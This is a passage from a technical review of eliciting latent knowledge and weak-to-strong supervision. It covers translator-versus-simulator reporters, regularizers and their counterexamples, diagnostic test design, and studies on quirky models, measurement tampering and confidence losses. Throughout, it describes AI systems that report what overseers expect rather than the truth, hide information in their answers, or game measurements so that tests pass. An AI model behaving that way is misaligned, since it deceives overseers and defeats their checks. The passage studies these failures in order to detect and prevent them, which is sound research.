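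The direct translator computes each human node from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for each point in space, recording what is there. The translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which human value covers that point. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and runs human inference on them.

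Some invented numbers show how far apart their answers can be. After a clean theft, the predictor gives a 98% probability that the diamond is in the robber's pack and 2% that it is in the vault, but the footage still shows a diamond. Before seeing the footage, a person was 90% sure that the diamond would survive. The person also believes that the camera shows a diamond 99% of the time if it is there and 1% of the time if it isn't. The person's probability that it is still there becomes

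(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 99.9%.

The translator's answer is 2% and the simulator's is 99.9%.

Christiano and colleagues accept that no trained model will reason this neatly, but they see no reason why a method that works on a messy predictor should fail on a neat one.

### When the two nets differ

If both nets had the same nodes, the translator could copy the values across. Translation is harder when the two nets use different concepts, which is called an ontology mismatch. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, a short function can count the people. If the predictor represents molecules, the function must first group them into objects, which makes it longer. It is longer still if the predictor represents atoms or fields.

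Christiano and colleagues use this kind of physical mismatch as a mental picture, but don't think it is very likely. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which the model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may have no short explanation.

The simulator's requirements don't depend on any of this. It needs the human net, a way to do inference in it, and a way to read the video out of the predictor, none of which has to grow when the predictor does.

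Christiano and colleagues give a more precise version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell one that moves diagonally. To answer questions about an object, the translator must contain its exact pattern of cells and search the grid for it. The length of the pattern and the time needed to check it grow in proportion to the number of cells in the object. People's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, the simulator could be shorter and faster than the translator.

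*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier study of the same setting, describes how simulating the overseer could then fail. People build thick walls of unchanging cells to protect something. An adversary replaces part of a wall with cells that keep changing, while the number of live cells stays constant. Anyone who sees only the number of live cells will think the wall is intact, and a model that simulates such an overseer will report that it is, even though the predictor tracks every cell.

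### Penalties on length and computation

Developers could try to make training favor the truthful reporter by adding a regularizer, an extra penalty in the loss. If the labels contain no errors, training should then select the reporter with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues try a series of penalties and, for each one, look for a case in which it selects the wrong reporter.

The first proposal is that developers could penalize complexity, through weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or by stopping training early. When the predictor is small, this should favor the translator, which only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's nodes, while the simulator has to contain all the human concepts and the relations between them. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, would increase the advantage, because the translator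 would need only a few definitions but the simulator would still need most of the human net. However, the translator's definitions get longer as the mismatch between the human's concepts and the predictor's nodes grows, while the simulator stays the same length. With a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler even for a single question.

Penalizing computation looks more promising. The translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, but the simulator has to do its own inference in the human net. Exact inference can be extremely slow, so a simulator that does the best inference it can might need more and more time.

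This helps only if the training questions require hard inference. If people can answer them with easy inference, the simulator's running time is fixed, and a translator that has to look through a predictor with 10¹³ nodes could be slower. Some hard questions, such as those about the contents of an encrypted message, don't help either, because both reporters would fail on them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a cleverly designed dataset on which translation is reliably faster, and they consider this idea much more promising than a penalty on complexity.

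### Letting the translator pay for itself

Christiano had already worked on another way to offset the translator's length. A system that answers questions needs a model of people, and that model's answers must match the honest ones on questions that people answer reliably. This rules out most candidate models, so a system that already contains the honest function needs fewer bits to specify the right one. The saved bits help offset those needed to specify the honest function. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, identifies many problems with it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) and proposes patches for some of them.

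The 2021 report applies similar reasoning to the predictor. If a translator decides whether there is a diamond by testing whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, it works only with predictors in which those nodes have the right meaning. A simulator reads only the video, so it works with many more predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that the penalty on a reporter's length also include the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

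In the invented example below, there are 2^10,000 possible predictors, and it takes 10,000 bits to describe the real one.

| Reporter | Length in bits | Log₂ of the number of predictors it works with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Human simulator that stores a description of the predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other | 11,000 | 0 | 11,000 |

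The translator needs fewer bits here, but the simulator needs fewer if the predictor has a short description. A model of physics, for example, could have an enormous number of nodes that all follow the same few laws. If 500 bits were enough to describe it, the simulator that stores the description would need only 1,500 bits, while the translator would still need at least 3,000.

A good predictor also needs to represent the starting state of the world, including the people in it, and that can't be described so briefly. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the proposal, because both reporters help describe the people equally well, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

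### Reading the predictor early

The simulator needs the video, which the predictor computes last, but the translator could use nodes that the predictor computes earlier, such as those that represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the reporter for all the computation the predictor does to produce the activations that the reporter reads. They add a penalty for the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

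Suppose the predictor works through events in order. At step 3 a robber puts a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, at step 7 the robber takes the diamond, and at step 10 the screen rips. The translator can answer after step 7, but the simulator has to continue to step 10 to predict that people will notice the theft.

A more competent robber reverses the order by tampering with the camera at step 3, so well that nobody will ever find a clue, and deciding only at step 7 whether to take the diamond. What people will believe is then settled at step 3, before the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. A reporter could stop as soon as it has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. It would be faster than the translator, but it would report this diamond as safe even if the robber takes it. If the shortcut ever saves time on the training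 data, training could select it. This reporter is a mixture of the two functions, because it computes the truth unless it first computes what people will believe.

### Checking answers against one another

A false answer can look reasonable alone but fit badly with other answers. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the planned actions sometimes include a step, X, that looks harmless, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, but is part of an attack on the camera. When X occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering, while people assign 1%. Both assign a 1% probability to defending the diamond. The predictor therefore predicts footage with a diamond about 50% of the time, while people expect it about 2% of the time.

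The simulator gets the 50% from the predictor but, as a person would, treats tampering and a successful defense as equally likely causes of the footage. In cases with X, it gives a probability of about 25% to tampering and about 25% to the diamond being safe. It gives well under 1% to both being true, though the figure would be about 6% if the two were independent. The translator gives 49% to tampering and 1% to the diamond being safe, without this negative correlation. An unexplained negative correlation would therefore be a sign of simulation, and developers could penalize it.

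A reporter could avoid the penalty by starting from simulated answers, searching for correlations that would look suspicious, and adjusting its answers to remove them. It would need to know where people's expectations are wrong. It could find these errors by running the whole predictor many times, but a much smaller model might also find them. If the human net has size N and the predictor has size 10¹²N, a model of size 2N might find enough of the errors with little computation.

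Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample is far from conclusive. They cite a result in complexity theory that a weak verifier can check many more claims with two powerful provers than with one, if it questions them separately and neither knows what the other was asked. This works because it is hard for the provers to keep a false story consistent. Checks on randomly chosen sets of inputs might similarly make honest answers the easiest to compute.

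### Proposals from the 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, and paid out $274,000.

A simulator gives the same answers in any two worlds with identical footage, whereas the translator's answers depend on what happened. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter answers that the diamond is gone in 10% of cases with such footage, and it selects those cases by scrambling the numbers in the predictor's state. Its answers vary with the state but are unrelated to whether anyone took the diamond. It also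 passes training, because it gives the expected answer whenever a person would be certain.

Other entrants tried to detect the simulator from its activations. A simulator should contain a model of human reasoning, so another model might be able to use its activations to predict human behavior. Developers could then penalize reporters for which this works. But a scrambled simulator can give the same answers while being very hard to adapt to any other purpose.

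The most common prize-winning idea was to reward answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Honest answers should help, but a reporter could also help by hiding information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants proposed restricting the wording and requiring consistency, but the reporter could still encode information in details that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center could exclude such irrelevant questions, but any scene with possible tampering also leaves many relevant details open.

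The table gives more of the proposals.

| Proposal | Why it might favor translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize answers that change abruptly when the predictor's state changes slightly | a simulator's answer flips at the point where tampering becomes too quick to see | the predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" changes the state slightly and the world a lot |
| Compress the predictor's state until no model can reconstruct the video from it | a simulator needs the video | the compressor may run the simulator itself and keep only the conclusions |
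| Edit the state until the reporter's answer changes, rerun the predictor, and check whether the other answers still make sense | in a real translation, the edit changes the fact itself, and its consequences follow | the reporter may watch one spot for signs of editing, then simulate a person's answers about the edited scene |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | a small update to a translator may be simpler than a switch to simulation | the predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting, which needs a new translation |
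| Have the predictor pass some of its work to a model of human reasoning | an accurate description of the scene lets that model do useful work | a fictitious scene, with a computer running the calculation the predictor needs, may get more work out of it |
| Train on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators | the reporter may extrapolate to the truth | it may learn to simulate an evaluator only somewhat better than the last one |

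Most of these counterexamples depend on the assumption that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, so that a simulator remains simpler and faster even with a random seed or a layer of scrambling added. The counterexamples show that the proposals fail if this assumption is true, but the number of failed proposals is not evidence for the assumption. Some counterexamples need further pessimistic assumptions, such as that a compressor could always run the simulator with a reasonable amount of computation. The Center doubts this, and expects that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate people in others.

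If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat an action as unsafe if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter is probably not simulating a person if it gives a frightening answer where that person would see nothing wrong. This reasoning would fail if developers trained reporters to raise alarms or to differ from one another.

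### What pretraining has already paid for

The student may learn to report the truth because doing so takes little extra computation. If it has already worked out whether a piece of code runs correctly, it only has to report the result. Predicting a careful engineer's verdict might require simulating ten minutes of the engineer's reading and testing. An imitation that used less computation would sometimes get the engineer's labels wrong, which would raise its loss. If it predicted 97% of 1,000 labels correctly, its loss would be about 194 bits, by the formula used earlier for unpredictable mistakes. A function that reported the truth would have a loss of only 81 bits if 1% of the labels were wrong.

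But a student could imitate the engineer with little extra work by using its own knowledge of the code and adding a rule for a predictable bias, such as a preference for tidy comments.

The student may also already have a detailed model of people. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor in a world with people needs to model their behavior, and that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse that model. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* adds that the questions use human concepts, so any system that answers them has to learn the human model of the world. Simulation then needs only a few more bits to connect the human model to the student's own through the observations, while translation needs a separate mapping between their concepts. Both points seem especially strong for a language model, whose pretraining consists largely of predicting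 what people write.

The 2021 report nevertheless concentrates on reporters that build their own model of people. It argues that this simulator can be simpler than the translator even if it reuses nothing from the predictor, so preventing reuse wouldn't solve the problem.

Pretraining on human text may also have made translation simpler. The SmartVault predictor learns from video and can develop concepts unlike any human ones, but a language model learns from sentences that already use human concepts. Christiano and colleagues think it possible that language models mostly think in the same terms as people, and also possible that some of their thinking is quite alien and will become more so as they improve. If the first possibility is right, the two functions may differ little in length. If the second is right, translation would become more complex in exactly the areas where the model knows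 more than its supervisor.

Even a student with a detailed model of people may not have applied it to the item it is judging. Pretraining does little to reward working out which bug a particular engineer would overlook in a piece of code, so finetuning would have to teach the student to do that. Finetuning may also have to teach it to work out the correct answer, since a model that can check code when asked doesn't necessarily check all the code it reads.

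Ordinary finetuning doesn't penalize computation either. A standard language model sends each piece of text through the same number of layers, whether the task is easy or hard, so a faster function doesn't have a lower loss. Speed matters mainly because a student can't exactly learn a function that takes more steps than its layers allow. This limit could rule out a faithful simulation of a long human deliberation, but a student that writes out its reasoning before answering can take many more steps.

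### Evidence from simplicity bias

Harris and colleagues cite three studies from 2019 as evidence of simplicity bias. Kalimeris and colleagues and Rahaman and colleagues found that networks tended to learn simple functions early in training. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that networks with random weights often compute simple functions, which would give those functions an advantage even before training begins.

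Harris and colleagues conjecture that a pretrained language model may correct its supervisor's errors because the intended behavior is the simplest fit to nearly correct feedback. They see support in the success of plain weak-to-strong training and in the gains from generative finetuning. They also expect the same bias toward simple fits to lead the model away from the truth when a simple heuristic, such as agreeing with the user, greatly reduces the loss.

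Given these findings, it is reasonable to expect the simpler function to have an advantage, especially early in training. The findings don't show which of the two functions is simpler for a pretrained student, which depends on what the student already represents. In Krestnikov's experiments with false mathematics, making the false rule longer did not increase the preference for correct answers, which is a reason not to assume that networks rank functions by the length of their descriptions.

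A more direct comparison would train two copies of the same pretrained model on items the supervisor gets wrong. One copy would learn from the true labels and the other from the supervisor's answers, and researchers would compare how many examples and training steps each needed. If the supervisor's answers took far longer to learn, this would support the view that the student learns the truth, at least for that supervisor and that model. However, the experiment would show only how easily the student learns each function when the labels require it. Researchers need a diagnostic set to find out which function it learns when the labels fit both.

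## Tests on which the truth and the supervisor disagree

A student that has learned the truth and one that has learned to predict the supervisor give the same answer on every item the supervisor gets right. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, 80% of an ordinary test set therefore can't show which of the two a student has learned. Overall accuracy mixes these items with the informative ones. It is even more misleading if the test labels come from the supervisor, because a student that predicts the supervisor then gets a perfect score.

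### Building and scoring a diagnostic set

To be useful, each item in a diagnostic set should meet these conditions:

- The experimenter knows the truth from a source other than the supervisor, such as an expert, a calculation or the result of running some code.
- The supervisor's wrong answer is predictable. An item that a rater gets wrong by a slip doesn't qualify, because a good model of the rater would still predict the right answer.
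- The student is able to give the true answer. Researchers can check this with a copy of the student trained on true labels.
- At least one other wrong answer is possible. On a yes-or-no question, a student that guesses will appear to copy half of the supervisor's mistakes.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four possible answers each, and the supervisor gets 800 right. The 200 it gets wrong form the diagnostic set. The three invented students below all score 85% overall.

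| Student | Right answers on the 800 items the supervisor gets right | True answer on the 200 diagnostic items | Supervisor's answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 150 | 17 | 33 |
| B | 800 | 50 | 140 | 10 |
| C | 800 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Student A mostly gives the truth. It makes 50 mistakes on the diagnostic items, and 17 of them match the supervisor's, about what random choice among three wrong answers would produce. Student B makes 150 mistakes, and 140 of them match the supervisor's, compared with about 50 expected by chance. It has mostly learned to predict the supervisor. Student C has the same accuracy as B, even on the diagnostic items, but its answers there are spread as if it were guessing. One has to look at which wrong answers a student gives, as shown in the last two columns, to tell copying from confusion.

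The set also needs to be large enough to keep sampling error small. With 200 items, the sampling error on B's 70% is about 6 percentage points either way, but it would be about 20 points with only 20 items.

The result also depends on the training labels. Only if they were all correct does the diagnostic set show which function inductive bias favored.

### Asking about French without knowing French

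*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) proposes an experiment in which the training labels are correct. It starts with a model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. People who know no French ask it questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and about word meanings in a dictionary, but they can't check its answers about a writer's tone. Developers finetune the model on the questions that these people can check. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone, and their grades are not used for training.

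| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | yes | yes | yes |
| The model answers questions about it accurately | yes | yes | ? |

The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. If its answers about tone are poor, they may not reflect what it has learned. But questions about tone could also be harder than questions about grammar. Christiano therefore suggests testing on one fixed subject and comparing a model trained on that subject with one that wasn't.

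He guessed that training on two subjects would not be enough to get accurate answers on the third. He expected better results if people also penalized implausible answers about tone. If someone asks whether a writer is angry or sad and the model gives the dictionary meaning of a phrase, the person can see that it hasn't answered the question. People could also check whether the model's account of the tone fits the literal meaning of the sentence.

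These checks would eliminate many bad answers, but some convincing false ones would pass. Training for plausibility might make the model's false answers more convincing. Christiano hopes that if the model has to be accurate on two subjects and plausible on the third, telling the truth about all three may be the easiest thing to learn.

To tell the two functions apart, the bilingual graders would have to record whether each answer is right and, if it is wrong, whether it matches the supervisor's. For example, *C'est du propre !* is literally about something clean, but French speakers use it to express disapproval. A supervisor relying on a dictionary might conclude that the writer is pleased. The answer "disapproving" would then match the truth, "pleased" would match the supervisor, and "frightened" would match neither.

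Christiano thought a model like GPT-3 would probably fail for more ordinary reasons than having learned to tell people what they want to hear. He also worried that the test was too favorable to honesty, since pretraining text contains many honest explanations of French sentences and few convincing false ones. A program that plays StarCraft and has never read about the game would be a harder test.

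### Correct labels and habits from pretraining

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to choose the better of two responses on one task, then tested them on another, using 69 pairs of tasks. They did not deliberately add a supervisor's mistakes to the training labels, so any competing function had to arise without them.

Many results looked encouraging. For example, after training on Python problems, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. But good answers also tend to look like ordinary internet text, so the model could have learned to prefer that kind of text.

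The researchers therefore built tests in which the reply that follows the instructions differs from the one that sounds typical. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, with a note that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the reply that broke the instructions. They also favored accurate answers when the instructions called for inaccurate ones, and they imitated common human misconceptions.

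Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model with a simple rule that chooses the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one the pretrained model predicts better. The trained model agreed with the rule on 70% of test items but was right on only 66%. Because agreement was higher than accuracy, the formula used earlier for supervisors implies that the model repeated more than half of the rule's mistakes. Larger models repeated even more of them and were, on average, no more accurate on the tests designed to expose such failures.

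It's less clear that the model was following this rule. If the model had learned the rule from its training data, it should have followed it more closely after training on tasks where the rule works well, but the correlation was only 0.2. The researchers suggest that the model may have picked up features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, though they consider their evidence weak. In these tests, the model often didn't learn to track the truth, but it didn't clearly learn a model of the people who supplied the labels either.

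Clymer and colleagues then used 15 of the hardest pairs to compare training methods. They measured each method's improvement over the low-perplexity rule as a share of the accuracy the model could reach if trained on the target task. The highest possible score was about 48%. Standard finetuning scored 4%, and the best method, which judges responses by a single direction in the model's activations, scored 12%. Even that method was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs.

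For most pairs, including one about sycophancy, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the target task completely changed how the model generalized. But a model that had learned to prefer short responses still did so when 10% of its training examples favored long ones. Developers can add target-task examples only if they know the correct labels for some of them.

### False examples in the prompt

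Examples in a prompt can also supervise a model without changing its weights. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labeled examples of a classification task and then a new item to classify. In one version, they consistently replaced each class's label with another class's, so all texts about sports might be labeled "business". Because these mistakes are systematic, a model that predicts the supervisor should label the next sports text "business" too.

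GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, averaged 65.5% accuracy on 14 datasets after correct examples and 37.4% when every example was wrong, a gap of 28 percentage points. The gap was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 when half the examples were wrong.

Nine of the datasets had more than two classes, so the researchers could distinguish errors caused by copying the false pattern from errors caused by confusion. They counted how often GPT-J chose the label that the false pattern predicted. After 40 examples, it chose that label twice as often as it had before seeing any, so the drop in accuracy was at least partly due to copying.

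To find when the false answer appeared during the model's computation, Halawi and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to the activations of earlier layers. On most datasets, accuracy after correct examples and accuracy after false examples were similar until about layer 13, then diverged. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy after false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its accuracy after correct examples fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

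Much of the copying came from attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. Removing five heads that looked up the labels of similar examples reduced the gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9%. The researchers selected these heads using a separate toy task, not the 14 datasets.

GPT-J's output therefore often matched the supervisor's answer, while its intermediate layers gave the true answer more often than the output did. The pattern was weaker in some other models. Switching off the late layers raised accuracy after false examples from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. On all 14 datasets, however, decoding from layer 19 of Llama 2 7B worked better than running the whole model.

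When every example is labeled wrongly, a model might reasonably treat the labels as the user's own naming scheme and continue it, which would not mean that it had adopted a false belief. To test whether the model was only learning new names, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The intermediate layers then did no better than chance, so the ordinary meaning of the labels had mattered. But the experiment measures how models continue a pattern in a prompt, and finetuning on mostly correct labels may have a different effect.

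### Alice's answers and Bob's

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks for words such as "not" or "never". The researchers finetuned eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 yes-or-no datasets, which gave 96 finetuned models.

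The models were trained to give correct answers for Alice and false ones for Bob, so their outputs don't show which function training favors. The probes were trained on activations from Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn either. The two answers differ on Bob's prompts, so testing a probe there can show which one it learned.

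Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer on Bob's prompts, even on items where he and Alice disagree. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

The hardest test changed both the name and the difficulty. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's items and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

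| Probe | AUROC on hard items |
|---|---|
| Trained to predict Bob's answers, tested on his prompts | 0.53 |
| Best method trained only on Alice's easy items, tested on Bob's prompts | 0.79 |
| Trained on true labels, tested on Alice's prompts | 0.87 |

The best method closed about 75% of the gap, compared with 89% when the items did not also become harder. CCS and a related method based on PCA, which need almost no labels, each closed 54% when they used only Alice's easy items. When they used all the items, as intended, the figures fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for the PCA method.

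The probes may succeed because the model has to work out the truth to give Bob's answer. For example, it has to compute the correct sum to determine whether the first digit is one too high. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the best method closed 86% of the gap on the task where Bob only looks for negative words, compared with 81% on addition.

A more serious concern is that finetuning taught each model the correct answers to the same kinds of questions under Alice's name, including the hard ones. A student trained only on a fallible supervisor's labels gets no such training. The result therefore shows that a model can keep the truth available while it outputs a mistake it was trained to make, but not that the truth would be as easy to find if every label came from Bob.

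When the prompt wording varied between items, the average share of the gap that probes closed for Mistral 7B fell from 63% to 41%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness reversed most of that drop.

They also built a detector that learns what activations normally look like on Alice's easy items and flags unusual ones. It distinguished Bob's hard items from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector was less accurate on datasets where the model had not learned to answer very differently for Bob, which suggests that it was picking up the change in behavior and not just Bob's name.

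### Measurements that look right

Developers often judge an AI system's work with automatic measurements, such as tests that a program has to pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses such measurements in place of the supervisor. One example is a function that is supposed to add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

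The training data has a trusted part, where every measurement matches the truth, and an untrusted part, where some don't. It includes the measurements for both parts but no labels showing which of the untrusted ones are false. In the diagnostic items, every measurement is positive, but some items are real successes and others are fakes. A method's score is the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake.

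A truth-tracking function would score 1. A function that gave only the measured result would score 0.5, because the measurements are the same for real successes and fakes. A score well below 0.5 means the method rates fakes above real successes, so it has learned something that matches neither function. The researchers tested simple finetuning and several probe-based methods on four datasets.

| Dataset | Measurements | Truth | Result |
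|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs that guard or steal a diamond | the vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | whether the diamond is in the vault | four methods clearly better than simple finetuning |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | what an auditor would find | whether the money is in the bank | best probe better than simple finetuning; some methods rated fakes above real successes |
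| Instructions for editing a text | three properties of the edited text | whether the text met one particular condition | best probe better than simple finetuning, but far below a probe trained on the truth |
| Short programs | test results | whether the program is correct | no clear improvement over simple finetuning |

Roger and colleagues describe the performance of the best methods inconsistently. In their discussion, they write that these methods almost matched probes trained on the truth for the diamonds and the stories, but when they describe the individual results, they write that none came close. In both places, they report an improvement over simple finetuning.

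One of the more successful methods looks for failed tampering. If a thief fakes the diamond's hardness but not its shine, the measurements disagree. A probe can learn to recognize such cases without labels for the truth, then look for similar activations in cases where all the measurements agree. The method did best on the stories. The text-editing and short-program datasets have no failed attempts that leave strong evidence, which may be why the methods did worse there, though the researchers are unsure. With human supervisors, disagreement between raters might provide a similar clue, but raters who all share a misconception would not disagree about it.

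The researchers planted the false measurements by writing templates or having language models generate cases. They didn't train a model to tamper with measurements or avoid detection. A model trained that way might produce fakes that these methods would miss.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work often tests whether researchers can recover something a model has learned to conceal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. Neither the training data nor the prompt stated the word, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered it by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One method that worked was the logit lens, which Halawi and colleagues had used to read predictions from intermediate layers.

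This is a favorable result for methods of extracting knowledge, but it is only indirect evidence about weak supervision, because the model was hiding one word and had not learned a supervisor's false answers to many questions. Cywiński and colleagues call their setting a proof of concept and recommend testing the methods on more complex models.

*MechELK* (2026) still uses quirky models in one of its three benchmarks, which has 1,200 factual questions, and its experiments include models as large as Llama 3 70B. It also measures false alarms, in which a method reports hidden knowledge that isn't there. Without this measure, a method could look successful by treating every wrong answer as a sign that the model secretly knows the right one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of using outside tools to interpret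 its activations.

Recent methods can recover hidden information in some settings. But a stated opinion can still mislead many methods that don't use true labels for the task, as Alice's opinion did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments and the professor's did in the 2026 math problems.

### Human mistakes and harder items

Planted mistakes may be easier to separate from the truth than human ones. Bob's mistakes follow a short rule, and the model can tell from his name when to apply it. Human mistakes have many causes and aren't marked by a keyword. Well-known misconceptions could be an exception, because pretraining data often includes explanations of why they are wrong.

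Researchers can include human mistakes in a test by having non-experts label the training data and experts grade the results. Mallen and colleagues describe this approach, called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The best questions would be those on which most non-experts choose the same wrong answer. Researchers could use them to measure directly how often the model copies human mistakes, at least in areas where experts know better.

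It still couldn't rule out that the student had learned to predict the experts, because predicting them and reporting the truth give the same answer on every item the experts get right. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could likewise do well on all of their own tests by imitating human judgments. They suggest using tasks on which models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text, where the text itself supplies the correct answer.

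A student may also report the truth on easy items and switch to the supervisor's answer on harder ones. An overall average can hide this switch. If a student gives the supervisor's answer on 5% of easy diagnostic items, 15% of moderately hard ones and 30% of the hardest, its overall rate is about 17% when the three groups are the same size. Researchers should therefore report results by difficulty. They should also compare them with the results of a copy trained on true labels, because the student may simply know less about the harder items.

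Christiano expects only a few major steps in difficulty. People can answer a first group of questions quickly and a second after careful thought. On a third group, even careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and on a fourth they never find the right answer. Experiments can test whether honesty carries over from the first group to the second and from the second to the third, but nobody can supply the answers needed to score a test on the fourth. Because developers will have only a few earlier steps from which to predict the last one, Christiano prefers experiments with three to five categories of questions to experiments with thousands.

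## Loss terms that let the student disagree with its supervisor

A diagnostic set can show that a student copies its supervisor's mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the copying. Ordinary cross-entropy penalizes the student for departing from a weak label even when the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore tried adding an auxiliary confidence loss, a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer even when that answer disagrees with the weak label.

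### How the confidence loss works

For a yes-or-no item, let f be the probability the student gives to "true", w the probability in the weak label, and h the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The loss is

(1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h),

where CE is cross-entropy and α is a weight between 0 and 1. This is the same as training the student on a single blended label,

(1 − α)w + αh.

Suppose the student gives "true" a probability of 80% and the weak label is a definite "false". Then f is 0.8, w is 0 and h is 1, so the blended label equals α. With natural logarithms, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds is f minus the blended label, or 0.8 − α. When this gradient is positive, training lowers the probability of "true".

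| Weight α | Blended label | Gradient | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | strong pull towards "false" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | weaker pull towards "false" |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 | almost no pull |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.10 | push towards "true" |

Burns and colleagues used a maximum weight of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. If this were the only training item, a student with a weight of 0.75 would settle at a 75% probability of "true" and keep its answer. With a weight of 0.5, it would move towards 50%, where a slight further fall would change h to 0 and restore the full pull towards "false". The student can keep its answer more easily when the supervisor is unsure. If the weak label gave "true" a probability of 30%, the blended label at a weight of 0.5 would be 0.65, high enough for the student to do so.

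Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for rounding so that exactly half of the items in each batch count as "true", which makes the student less likely to reinforce the same answer to everything. In a batch of 32, only the 16 items with the highest probabilities count as "true", so an item at 80% could still round to "false". This balancing made a large difference in a few settings and little in most. It assumes that developers know what share of the items is true. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions, but a supervisor that labels too many items "true" would then pass on that tendency.

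The weight starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training. Halfway through this warm-up, the weight for the largest students is 0.375, and the gradient in the example is 0.425. The warm-up presumably lets the student learn what the task is from the weak labels, since its own answers mean little before that.

### Results on the language tasks

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole performance gap.

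Students trained with the confidence loss also agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes, and they overfitted less to the weak labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, stopping training when the student was most accurate, rather than when it best matched the weak labels, raised PGR by about 15 points with plain finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

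Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss also had little effect or did harm when the student was only somewhat stronger than its supervisor, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. In these cases the student's own answers may be no better than the weak labels, so preserving those answers would help little.

### Reinforcing a wrong answer

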